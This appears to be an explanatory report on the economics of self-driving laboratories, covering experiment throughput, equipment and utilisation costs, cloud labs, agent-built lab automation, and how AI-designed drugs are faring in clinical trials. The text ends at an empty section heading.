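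Early results can mislead when a reaction changes over time. Olsen and colleagues measured ATP, the molecule that supplies the energy, in their new mixture and in the widely used older one. The levels were similar after half an hour, so comparing ATP at that point would not have shown which mixture was better. ATP in the older mixture then fell almost to zero, while the new mixture kept a steady supply and made about twice as much protein.

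The rule for stopping is therefore similar to the one for replacing a test with a prediction. Stopping is worthwhile if the remaining time costs more than the chance of rejecting a good candidate multiplied by that candidate's value. If the rest of a run costs $100 and a good candidate is worth $10,000, stopping makes sense only when the chance that the candidate is good is below 1%. A laboratory can estimate that chance by first letting some poor-looking runs finish.

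### How waiting time limits learning

An algorithm can't learn from a result before the reaction has finished. The number of learning rounds is roughly

rounds = time available / (waiting time + time for set-up, measuring and choosing)

The table shows how many rounds fit into 30 days of continuous work.

| Incubation | If everything else takes 4 hours | If everything else is instant |
|---|---|---|
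| 6 hours | 72 | 120 |
| 20 hours | 30 | 36 |
| 30 hours | 21 | 24 |

If incubation takes 20 hours, perfect robots and instant decisions would add only six rounds. Shortening the incubation to 6 hours would add 42 rounds, but the laboratory would then measure how much protein a mixture makes in 6 hours, which may favour different recipes.

Laboratories usually save time by running tests in parallel. At one mixture a day, Ginkgo's laboratory would have needed 78 days to test a set of 78, but it can test the whole set on one plate in a day. With ten plates per round, the laboratory could test 36,000 mixtures in 46 rounds, or about a month and a half.

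Parallel tests give more data per round but not more rounds, so some of the 780 tests on ten plates will be unnecessary. The waste hardly matters when the ingredients of each reaction cost 3 cents, but it would matter a lot for a catalyst that takes more than a day to make.

A laboratory can also start a new batch before the last one has finished. If it starts one every 6 hours, it runs four batches a day instead of one. Each new design can still use only results from batches that started about a day earlier, so after 30 days the laboratory has four times as much data but no chain of decisions longer than about 30 steps. Overlapping batches therefore works well for exploring many possibilities but helps less when each experiment depends on the one before.

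The project completed only six rounds in six months, far fewer than the incubation time allowed. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. Some of that time went on running many plates per round, and some presumably on making extract, buying new ingredients and improving the procedure. A faster language model would have made little difference to the schedule, but quicker preparation might have allowed several more rounds.

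### Sharing scarce instruments

Waits get longer when several projects need the same machine. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Depending on which machines were free, the staff also ran some plates for only 6 hours, with shaking. These changes let the work continue but made results harder to compare, since a mixture could look better just because it had incubated longer. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times and could account for them.

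The problem is more serious for instruments that a single laboratory can't afford. Many research groups share a synchrotron, for example, which is a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Each group gets a limited number of hours, known as beam time, and may have to wait months for more. Time on the best electron microscopes can be scarce for the same reason.

Fast analysis is especially valuable there because it also lowers the instrument cost of each measurement. Suppose a group has 48 hours of beam time and each measurement takes 10 minutes. If the researchers take another 10 minutes to study each result and choose the next measurement, the beam sits idle half the time and they get 144 measurements. Software that chooses immediately would give them 288. If an hour of beam time is worth $1,000, each 10-minute pause wastes about $167, more than the $60 of thinking time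 in the worked example.

Choosing measurements well could save more instrument time. Suppose a complete scan of one sample takes 72 measurements, so the group can scan four samples in its 48 hours. If an algorithm found the important features with 24 measurements per sample, the group could study twelve. But the algorithm might skip a region containing something unexpected, and the group may not notice until its time is over. To reduce this risk, the group could reserve some of the saved hours for measurements that the algorithm didn't choose.

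An accelerator costs almost as much to run whether or not a group finishes early, so finishing early saves the facility little money. The benefit comes from what that group or the next user does with the extra hours. Those hours may go unused if changing samples takes a technician an hour and nobody is available at night.

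## The cost of building and keeping an automated laboratory

An automated laboratory costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy. Its owner has to buy instruments and robots, connect them with software, pay specialists to maintain them, and rebuild part of the system when the research changes. These fixed costs are K in the formula, and they can easily exceed what the robots save if the laboratory runs too few experiments.

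### What the equipment costs

*Review of low-cost self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science* (Lo, Baird and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 systems with estimated costs from $50 to $30,000. The cheapest mixes coloured light, so students can learn how a closed loop works without using chemicals. Lo and colleagues call a cheap system that stands in for an expensive one a "frugal twin". One team built a $450 synthesis robot, MIK-I, to practise before building a far more capable machine. They found that the pumps needed a separate calibration for each liquid, a problem they would also have met on the expensive machine.

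In research laboratories, the measuring instruments often cost more than the robot. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboChem-Flex, a flow system made largely from 3D-printed and widely available parts. It costs about $5,000 if the laboratory already has access to a suitable instrument. A common choice is a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which identifies molecules by how their atoms respond to a magnetic field.

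| Equipment | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Light-mixing kit for teaching | $50 |
| MIK-I synthesis robot | $450 |
| RoboChem-Flex, using shared instruments | $5,000 |
| Opentrons OT-2 pipetting robot | from $7,500 |
| Chemputer, a robot for organic synthesis | $30,000 |
| Benchtop NMR spectrometer | from $40,000 |
| First RoboChem, without its NMR spectrometer | $50,000 |
| High-end robotic system, without measuring instruments | often over $100,000 |
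| Full-size NMR spectrometer | up to hundreds of thousands |

Chemistry World's *'Human-in-the-loop' approach could cut costs of robotic labs by 90%* gives the 90% saving as an upper limit. That figure matches the difference in price between the two RoboChem systems, $5,000 and $50,000, but neither price includes an NMR spectrometer. With the cheaper system, a chemist also has to carry the samples to a shared instrument. In one RoboChem-Flex campaign that had its own spectrometer, the software chose 35 experiments one after another. If a chemist had taken samples to a shared instrument once a day, those experiments would have taken 35 days, unless the software chose several at a time.

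That campaign had 50 experiments and appears to be the human-directed one in *La Agente Óptima*, where each experiment cost €4.65, excluding the cost of the platform. A $5,000 robot and a $40,000 spectrometer would add $900 to the cost of each experiment if the laboratory used them only for those 50, but $9 if it used them for 5,000.

Cheap equipment also limits what a laboratory can study. Lo and colleagues found no instrument for $10,000 or less that could reliably identify unknown compounds. This is a problem mainly for chemists trying to make something new, since those improving a known reaction already know which product to look for.

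### Connecting the equipment and looking after it

The price of a robot's parts doesn't include the labour of building it. If the parts cost $5,000 and a chemist paid $60 an hour takes 200 hours to build the robot, the labour costs $12,000, more than twice as much as the parts. A larger system usually needs permanent staff. In Agilent's *Shared Resource Facility Market Analysis*, which covers many kinds of shared research facilities, labour made up half of all costs in 2018, and the average facility had 3.2 employees.

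*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of 102 materials researchers. Efficiency was by far the most common reason for wanting automation, and 64% wanted to automate the slowest step in their work. That step varied widely, with some researchers waiting for battery cells and others for polymers, film measurements or instrument set-up, so no single machine would have helped them all.

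Single operations such as heating and mixing are often easy to automate, according to experts Hung and colleagues interviewed, but linking them is harder. A commercial workstation comes with its operations already linked and tends to be reliable, but its owner can't easily change it. A robot arm surrounded by separate instruments is more flexible, but laboratory staff have to make all the connections work. Respondents named incompatible instruments and unreliable procedures among their bottlenecks.

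The survey probably overstates interest in automation, because Hung and colleagues recruited through social media and their own contacts. It is also old for such a fast-moving field. At the time, most laboratories were at levels 0 to 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy, so people still connected the steps and made the decisions. Language-model agents can now make many of those decisions, but the physical problems have lasted longer. *Accelerating discovery in natural science laboratories with AI and robotics* (Cooper et al., 2025) still lists flexible autonomy and standardisation among the open challenges.

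### The break-even number of experiments

Suppose an experiment costs m by hand and a on an automated system with fixed cost K. Then n experiments cost nm by hand and K + na on the system. The two are equal when

n = K / (m − a)

The break-even number of experiments is the fixed cost, K, divided by the saving per experiment. The same formula works for a single year if K is the yearly fixed cost.

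A hypothetical laboratory spends $500,000 on equipment and its integration and expects them to last five years, which works out to $100,000 a year. Maintenance costs another $50,000 a year and a specialist $150,000, for a total of $300,000 a year. As in the earlier worked example, the robot removes three quarters of the $80 of hands-on labour in each experiment, saving $60. The laboratory therefore breaks even at 5,000 experiments a year.

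Whether the laboratory reaches 5,000 experiments a year depends on utilisation, the share of available time in which equipment does useful work. If each experiment occupies the system for an hour, it can run at most 8,760 a year.

| | 80% utilisation | 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per year | 7,008 | 2,190 |
| Fixed cost per experiment | $43 | $137 |
| Labour saved per experiment | $60 | $60 |
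| Result for the year | $120,000 saved | $169,000 lost |

The laboratory breaks even at 57% utilisation. Cheaper equipment would lower that figure, but even if the equipment and its maintenance were free, the laboratory would need to run 2,500 experiments a year to cover the specialist's salary, and it would still lose money at 25% utilisation. This is a strong argument for small systems that a chemist can look after alongside other work. At the same saving per experiment, the $5,000 robot with its $12,000 of assembly labour would pay for itself after 284 experiments.

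The calculation includes only labour. A drug company might accept a loss of $169,000 a year on a system that brought it a useful result several months sooner. Running unneeded experiments to raise utilisation would be a mistake, though, because each one still uses reagents.

### How busy the machines are

Few published measurements of utilisation come close to 80%. The flow-chemistry platform in *La Agente Óptima* was busy for about 27% of the agent's campaign. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, cites a McKinsey estimate that drug and biotechnology companies use their capital equipment at roughly 35% efficiency. At 35% utilisation, the laboratory in the example would lose about $116,000 a year.

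Some laboratory automation reported as heavily used can still be idle for most of the week. *An Automated Metrics System to Measure and Improve the Success of Laboratory Automation Implementation* describes software that logged at least 28 automated workstations over 20 months. The paper classed 90% of the automation as frequently used because it ran more than eight times a week. If a run takes two hours, eight runs fill only 16 of the week's 168 hours, or about 10%.

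A machine can also be idle while the system is running. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* reports an 8-hour colour-mixing run in which the pipetting robot mixed colours for 5 hours and 10 minutes. The system spent the other 3 hours moving samples between instruments, so the robot was idle 37% of the time even though nothing had broken.

A laboratory can sometimes cheaply reduce the time an expensive machine sits idle. Automata's *Applying automation lessons from manufacturing in the lab* describes a laboratory where a pipetting robot was idle for 3.5 hours of a six-hour process because the machines that heat and cool DNA samples were still running. Adding more of those machines doubled the robot's output. Automata sells laboratory automation, so it has a reason to pick a favourable case, but it makes sense to buy more of a cheaper machine when a shortage of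 them holds up the most expensive one.

Better scheduling can help without new equipment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* points out that many laboratories run jobs in the order they arrive and ignore how long instruments take to warm up. Because each job arrives as a fixed sequence of steps, the software can't group similar steps from different jobs. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) presents a scheduler for a platform that makes porous crystals. The scheduler searches for the task order that finishes soonest without exceeding any instrument's capacity, then starts each task only when the tasks it depends on have reached the right state.

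High utilisation has a cost of its own, because it makes users wait. In a standard model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before a job starts is

wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the utilisation. If the average job takes a day, users wait 8 hours at 25% utilisation and 4 days at 80%. A group that sends one large batch may not mind. A closed loop that needs 20 results in sequence would take about 30 days at 25% utilisation, waiting included, and 100 days at 80%.

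### Owning, sharing and renting

A laboratory that needs a machine only occasionally is usually better off renting it than buying it. Oregon State University's *CQLS Service Fees* lists a plate reader at $40 per half-day for outside users, so ten half-days a year would cost $400. Staff help costs more, at $85 an hour or above. RPI's *TECAN Freedom EVO 150 Liquid Handling Robot*, a page for a shared pipetting robot at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, lists staff rates of $77 to $253 an hour for the year to July 2026, and outside companies pay the most.

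Such facilities also struggle to keep their machines in use. Those in Agilent's survey had staff present for about 57 hours a week, so equipment that needs an operator could run for at most 34% of the week, however many users wanted it.

Cloud laboratories are meant to solve this by running around the clock for customers anywhere. Their prices are hard to find. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Price Quote*, a sample from June 2020, lists a plan for a start-up company at $30,295 a month after discounts of almost $25,000. The plan covers two experiments at a time, 300 hours of instrument time, storage and some cleaning and waste disposal. Advanced training in the company's software costs another $12,500, which brings the first year to about $376,000, excluding materials.

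That is more than the $300,000 a year for the hypothetical laboratory, but it buys access to many kinds of instrument and to the people who run them. The hourly price depends on use, so a customer who uses all 300 hours pays $101 for each, while one who uses 75 pays $404. The customer therefore pays for idle time under a subscription, whereas the facility bears that cost when it charges by the hour.

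Emerald Cloud Lab's *Efficiency* page says that its service lowers the cost of a scientific paper from $146,300 to $107,600, a saving of 26%, and lets a scientist process 7,064 samples a year instead of 2,220. The underlying study is available only on request. Cost per paper is a poor measure because one paper may contain ten times as much work as another. The sample figures imply a gain of about threefold, but Emerald's Brian Frezza said in The Guardian that its most skilled users do the work of ten scientists.

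An hourly facility is best for occasional work and for trying out a method. A cloud subscription makes sense for a young company that needs many instruments at once and would otherwise have to build a laboratory. Owning the laboratory is usually cheapest for a group that runs thousands of similar experiments a year. It is also the safest choice for work that needs frequent improvisation, because the people who notice a problem can walk over and change the set-up.

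### Cloud laboratories that changed course

Emerald and its rival Strateos set out to let anyone pay to run experiments remotely. In 2023 Strateos announced a shift to designing and installing private cloud laboratories at its customers' sites. It had just completed design projects worth millions of dollars with two of the 20 largest drug companies. Its chief executive said that drug companies wanted on-site laboratories.

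Strateos also ran a robotic laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. It opened in January 2020 and combined automated chemistry and biology. In September 2024, according to Fierce Biotech, Lilly was selling most of it to Arctoris, a contract research company, and the automation platform had moved to Oxford. Eli Lilly (2020) gives $90 million as the cost of a wider expansion of its San Diego research that included the robots, though that sum is sometimes quoted as the price of the laboratory alone.

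Neither announcement says that the business lost money, but both changes fit the break-even calculation. A large drug company has enough work to keep its own machines busy, and it avoids sending samples and confidential information to an outside lab. Small customers gain more from sharing a lab, but each needs different procedures, which are expensive to set up. A contract research company like Arctoris can combine work from many clients and choose which procedures to offer.

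### Central facilities or many small laboratories

Public research faces the same choice but doesn't need to make a profit. Canty and colleagues give detailed reasons for both central facilities and networks of smaller laboratories in an earlier version of their article, *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*.

The main argument for central facilities is about fixed costs. One large project pays for the same engineering once instead of several times, and funders see it as less risky than a single research group. A central facility can also employ specialists, train visitors and apply the same quality checks to all its data. But it may adapt slowly, it can hardly justify an instrument that only a handful of people want, and someone has to decide whose experiments run first.

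Small laboratories can change direction faster and build equipment for a narrow field, and they become more practical as hardware gets cheaper. Jason Hattrick-Simpers's students built a self-driving laboratory for less than $500. In the University of Toronto's *With AI and robotics, U of T students build 'self-driving' lab*, he warns that million-dollar systems could shut out researchers at less wealthy institutions. The drawback of a network is that its members have to agree on standards, keep checking one another's data, and settle who pays for materials and who gets the credit.

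Canty and colleagues also warn that a cheap system can cost more in the end if its data are poor. Suppose a $5,000 system has twice the random error of a $50,000 one. It needs four measurements to match the precision of one from the more expensive system. If each measurement costs $10, the three extra ones add $30 to each result, which uses up the $45,000 saved on equipment after 1,500 results.

One suggestion is to combine cheap local equipment with a central facility. A group could develop a procedure on a cheap copy of the equipment in its own lab, then send the finished version to the facility to run. It could also build a specialised instrument to the facility's standards and install it there temporarily. This seems the most sensible way to divide the work, because debugging a procedure takes time at the machine, while a central facility is better suited to running the finished procedure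 in volume.

### What public programmes pay for

Governments have begun to fund shared facilities directly. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced a network of programmable cloud laboratories that is meant to let researchers run automated experiments remotely. The Department of Energy's broader Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models, and includes robotic laboratories. It is too early to know whether either programme lowers the cost of a discovery.

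Public money also pays for the technology itself. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Canada First Research Excellence Fund supported the work on self-building laboratories described below, and the National Science Foundation funded a workshop that contributed to Canty and colleagues' article.

An equipment grant doesn't remove the other fixed costs. If a government paid the full $500,000 for the hypothetical laboratory, its owner would still spend $200,000 a year on maintenance and a specialist. The owner's break-even point would fall from 57% utilisation to 38%, or 3,333 experiments a year. Taxpayers would bear the equipment cost of $100,000 a year, so the total cost of each discovery would be the same.

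### Why changing the procedure is expensive

All these calculations assume that the laboratory keeps running the same kind of experiment, but research rarely works like that. A new question may need another instrument, a different container or an extra step, and specialists have to connect the hardware and write new control software. Much of what they know about how to make a particular set-up work is never written down. Moving one instrument can disrupt a procedure that used to run reliably.

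Another problem is that many instruments still save results in proprietary formats that other software can't easily read, as Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) note in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*. A person can copy the number from the screen, but an automated loop needs a program that decodes the file.

If setting up a new procedure stops the hypothetical laboratory from running experiments for three months, the laboratory still incurs $75,000 in fixed costs. At a saving of $60 per experiment, it would have to run the new procedure 1,250 times to recover that amount. A campaign of 100 experiments would recover $6,000.

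If its robots are busy 80% of the time between rebuilds, a laboratory that needs one such rebuild a year can run 5,256 experiments, just above the break-even number. If it changes procedure twice a year and needs two rebuilds, it can run only 3,504 and loses about $90,000. A trained chemist working by hand might start the new procedure the same afternoon.

### Self-Building Labs

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to have language-model agents do this engineering. A researcher gives the system a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and any existing software for controlling its instruments. The agents, which use GPT-6 Astra, then work out what is missing and build it.

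The first step is to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory in which robots can do trial runs. An agent identifies each device from photographs and looks for an existing 3D model. If it finds none, it builds an approximate one from the manufacturer's documents. It then arranges the models to match the room and corrects their positions using a camera on a robot's wrist.

Next, the agent plans the robot's movements in the simulation. A plan for carrying a plate across the room often works on the real robot straight away, but gripping or inserting a plate requires accuracy to a millimetre or less. For those steps, the agent experiments on the real robot, using cameras and force sensors to learn to recognise a successful insertion. This trial and error is too slow for routine chemistry, so the agent saves each successful method as an ordinary program, which runs without the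 language model and calls it only if something unexpected happens.

The agents can also design the layout. For a crowded glovebox, a sealed chamber for materials that react with air, they compared 10,000 combinations of equipment position and robot grip. This comparison and the designs for moving samples between workstations and between floors of a building were only simulated.

The main physical test was to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The system wrote a 236-command program for a pipetting robot, which filled a plate with 96 reactions. A robot arm then moved the plate to a sealing machine and on to a plate reader in 19 stages. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C and measured its glow for 8 hours. People made the stock solutions and pipetted them into the source plate by hand, and a person approved the plan before it ran.

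The test is good evidence that agents can connect several machines into a working procedure. It is much weaker evidence about discovery, because the material was already known and the agents ran only one plate, so no result guided a second round. The strongest glow came at the highest pH they tried, which suggests that a search for brighter dots should have continued at higher pH.

In another test, the system spent about 90 minutes building a digital twin of RoboChem-Flex and a model of its 28 fluid channels. After calibration, the model predicted when liquid would reach points along the tubing to within 1.4 seconds, for travel times of 5 to 10 minutes. The agent then ran ten photochemistry experiments under expert supervision. An operator had to help it set the depth of a needle because the cameras couldn't show how deep the needle was.

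The ninety-minute figure leaves out the later physical trials, and Bai and colleagues don't say how long an engineer would have taken. They did not measure whether any of their tests saved engineering time. Their paper names this measurement as the next step, and the *Self-Building Labs* website lists it as future work. People also had to step in when agents relied on doubtful assumptions, moved the robot too cautiously or kept disagreeing with each other.

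If agents shortened the three-month rebuild to one month, the hypothetical laboratory would recover its cost after 417 experiments instead of 1,250. If they shortened it to a week, that number would fall to about 100. To measure how much time agents save, researchers could give engineers and agents the same new procedure and record everyone's hours, including supervision. They should also check whether saved skills make the next procedure quicker to set up. *LabApprentice* includes a comparison of this kind, timing some runs in which the agent starts without saved skills.

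## From a laboratory result to a drug or material in use

A compound that works in a laboratory test is usually years away from treating patients, and a promising material is usually as far from factory production. In the cost formula, the work in between is validation, which costs V and succeeds with probability q. For a drug, V is so large that a small change in q can matter more than the laboratory's entire spending on experiments.

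### The steps after a promising result

Companies often start by repeating the experiment. *Reproducibility of science* reports that scientists at the drug company Bayer could replicate only about a quarter of the outside studies they checked, and Amgen's scientists only 11% of "landmark" studies. At those rates, a company has to check four to nine published results to find one it can build on. Robots could make these checks cheaper, since they are still laboratory work.

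A drug developer then tests the compound's toxicity in cells and animals and works out how to make it in larger amounts. Trials in people follow, in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises them using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | People | Duration | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
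| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Is it better than the alternative? | 25% to 30% |

The company then applies for approval. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, about 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved, so a company has to put about 13 candidates into trials for each one it sells.

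A new material has to last. The ETH group ran its best catalyst for 150 hours, but a year of continuous use in a factory is 8,760 hours. Engineers can shorten a durability test by running it hotter than normal, but this works only if heat speeds up the same damage that normal use causes. The manufacturer also has to scale up from milligrams to tonnes, and a gel that dries evenly in a flask may not do so in a tank. Customers then test the material in their own products, and for an aircraft part or a building, regulators have to accept it too.

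### What each stage costs

The widely quoted figure of $2.6 billion per approved drug comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), who surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs for *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. They included the cost of drugs that failed. Their estimates, in 2013 dollars, divide up as follows:

| | Before human trials | Human trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $430 million (31%) | $965 million (69%) | $1,395 million |
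| With the cost of capital | $1,098 million (43%) | $1,460 million (57%) | $2,558 million |

The cost of capital is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, which the study sets at 10.5% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent nine years before approval counts as about $2.46. This raises early research's share of the total cost, because companies pay for it long before they can sell anything.

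If everything before human trials were free, the cost of developing a new drug would fall by a factor of 1.45 in money spent, or 1.75 including the cost of capital. Cheaper laboratory work would therefore help, but it can't make drugs ten times cheaper by itself. The savings from laboratory work alone would be smaller than these figures, because the stage before human trials also includes animal tests.

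The companies supplied their figures in confidence, so outsiders can't check them. Other estimates are much lower. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites an average of about $879 million, based on data from 2000 to 2018. Costs also vary by disease. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $670.8 million and 10.8 years for the three phases of trials alone, including failures and the cost of capital.

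Trials take up an even larger share of the schedule than of the budget. They last a median of 8.3 years out of a total of 10 to 15, or 55% to 83% of the time.

No comparable cost study seems to exist for materials. How costs split between steps probably varies a lot, since a new catalyst may fit into an existing reactor while a new battery material may need its own factory.

### How well a test forecasts success

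A drug company wants to know whether a compound will help patients, but it can't give thousands of untested compounds to people, so it tests them on proteins, cells and animals. The predictive validity of a laboratory test is how well its results predict how a drug or material will perform in use.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a model to compare the value of better tests with that of more tests. Each candidate has a laboratory test score and a score for how well it would really do. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures the test's predictive validity. The test ranks every candidate correctly when ρ = 1 and does no better than chance when ρ = 0. A company takes forward only candidates above a certain test score. A stricter cut-off requires more screening, since finding a candidate in the top 1 in 1,000 means testing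 about 1,000.

Suppose 1% of candidates are good enough to become drugs. These are the candidates whose true score is at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. If a candidate's test score is y standard deviations above average, its true score is ρy on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that it is good is therefore

1 − Φ((2.33 − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

A typical candidate in the top 1 in 1,000 has a test score of 3.37. With ρ = 0.4, its expected true score is 1.35, well below the 2.33 needed to count as good, and its chance of being good is about 14%. With ρ = 0.5, the expected true score rises to 1.68 and the chance to 23%. The table gives results for other tests and cut-offs, averaged over all candidates above each cut-off.

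| Correlation with the true outcome | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

When the correlation is 0.4 and each candidate gets 1,000 tests, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many compounds, and raising it by 0.2 helps more than screening a hundred times as many. When the correlation is 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many compounds achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they studied.

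If taking each chosen candidate through trials costs $100 million, each success costs about $700 million at a 14% success rate and $430 million at 23%. At $1 per compound, the screening behind each success costs about $7,000, so making it free would save about a hundred-thousandth of the total.

A change of 0.1 in the correlation between drugs' laboratory scores and their results in patients is hard to detect. Scannell and Bosley expect most people in drug discovery to regard it as small or lost in experimental noise. Measuring a correlation of 0.4 to within 0.1 would take nearly 300 drugs with both kinds of result, and few companies have that many for one test. It is much easier to see that a robot has screened ten times as many compounds, so managers may put their money into screening more compounds when a more predictive test would help more.

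In the model, adding a second test can make decisions worse if its results closely follow those of the first but are only weakly related to the true outcome. AI models trained to predict a laboratory test's results carry this risk, because they may reproduce those results very well and still fail to predict the true outcome where the test does. A closed loop has a similar problem. It finds the highest-scoring candidate sooner but doesn't make the score more meaningful. In the GPT-5 protein search, for example, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes got a misleadingly low score in plates.

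### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, so research spending per approved drug rose roughly hundredfold. Scannell and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, Moore's law spelled backwards, because computer chips improved exponentially over much of the same period.

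Many laboratory tools were also improving quickly. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new chemical methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. If cheap experiments were enough, drugs should have become much cheaper.

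Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity fell at the same time. Once a good disease model has led to good drugs, companies move on to the remaining diseases, which have poor models. Researchers may also have relied too much on testing single proteins, which is fast but leaves out most of what happens in a body.

The table shows how this could cancel out the gains from faster screening. A company that tests 1,000 compounds per candidate with a correlation of 0.6 succeeds 35% of the time. If it later tests 100,000 per candidate but the correlation has dropped to 0.4, it succeeds only 28% of the time.

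This hypothesis is plausible, but Scannell and Bosley don't measure how far validity fell. It is also unlikely to explain the whole trend, because even a drop from 0.6 to 0.1 in this example would make successes only about 12 times rarer. Larger trials probably added to the cost. New drugs also have to compete with those already on the market, which Scannell and Bosley call the "better than the Beatles" problem.

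The decline in new drugs per dollar of R&D spending seems to have reversed since 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues attribute this partly to better information for choosing drug targets, including human genetics. That fits the idea that better forecasts matter more than faster screening.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Trial results for these drugs so far are good in phase 1 and ordinary in later phases.

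*Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis in which 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 were successful (88%), compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, the success rate was about 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same phase 2 rate, compared with an industry average of 29%, but notes that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials.

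These samples are small. In phase 1, with 21 successes out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. In phase 2, with four out of ten, it could be from 12% to 74%, so that result provides almost no evidence of an advantage. The phase 1 advantage also depends on which baseline is used, since the FDA says about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1.

Newer data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a comparison of small companies over the latest three years. In phase 1, 75% of programmes with verified AI involvement succeeded, a substantially higher rate than for similar programmes without AI. Success rates in phase 2 were about equal, and too few drugs had gone through phase 3 to compare. Roland calls the AI group relatively small but doesn't give its size.

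A higher pass rate in phase 1 may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Passing phase 1 also provides little evidence that blocking a particular protein helps patients, which is what phase 2 tests.

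Some AI drugs have failed during development. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wouldn't work well.

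Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the clearest test of AI because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a phase 2a trial, mainly of safety, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

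The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath:

| | Patients | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 |

The difference is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from these intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to almost 250 ml. The result is encouraging but could still be due to chance. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 ml as a statistically significant improvement over the placebo, although it is the change from the patients' starting point. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients, each treated for a year, began in September 2026 and should give a much clearer answer, with the main results due around October 2029.

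The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the biotech company Nimbus discovered and Takeda now owns. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. One of the trials had 1,108 participants (RTTNews, *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*). Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that works on the same protein, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

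These are strong results, but how much credit AI deserves is disputed. Nimbus used machine learning and physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research doesn't like the label "first AI-approved drug". The company also chose a protein that scientists already knew was a promising target. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help find a better molecule for a known target. It provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets, which would do the most to help drugs pass phase 2 trials.

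### Speed to the first trial

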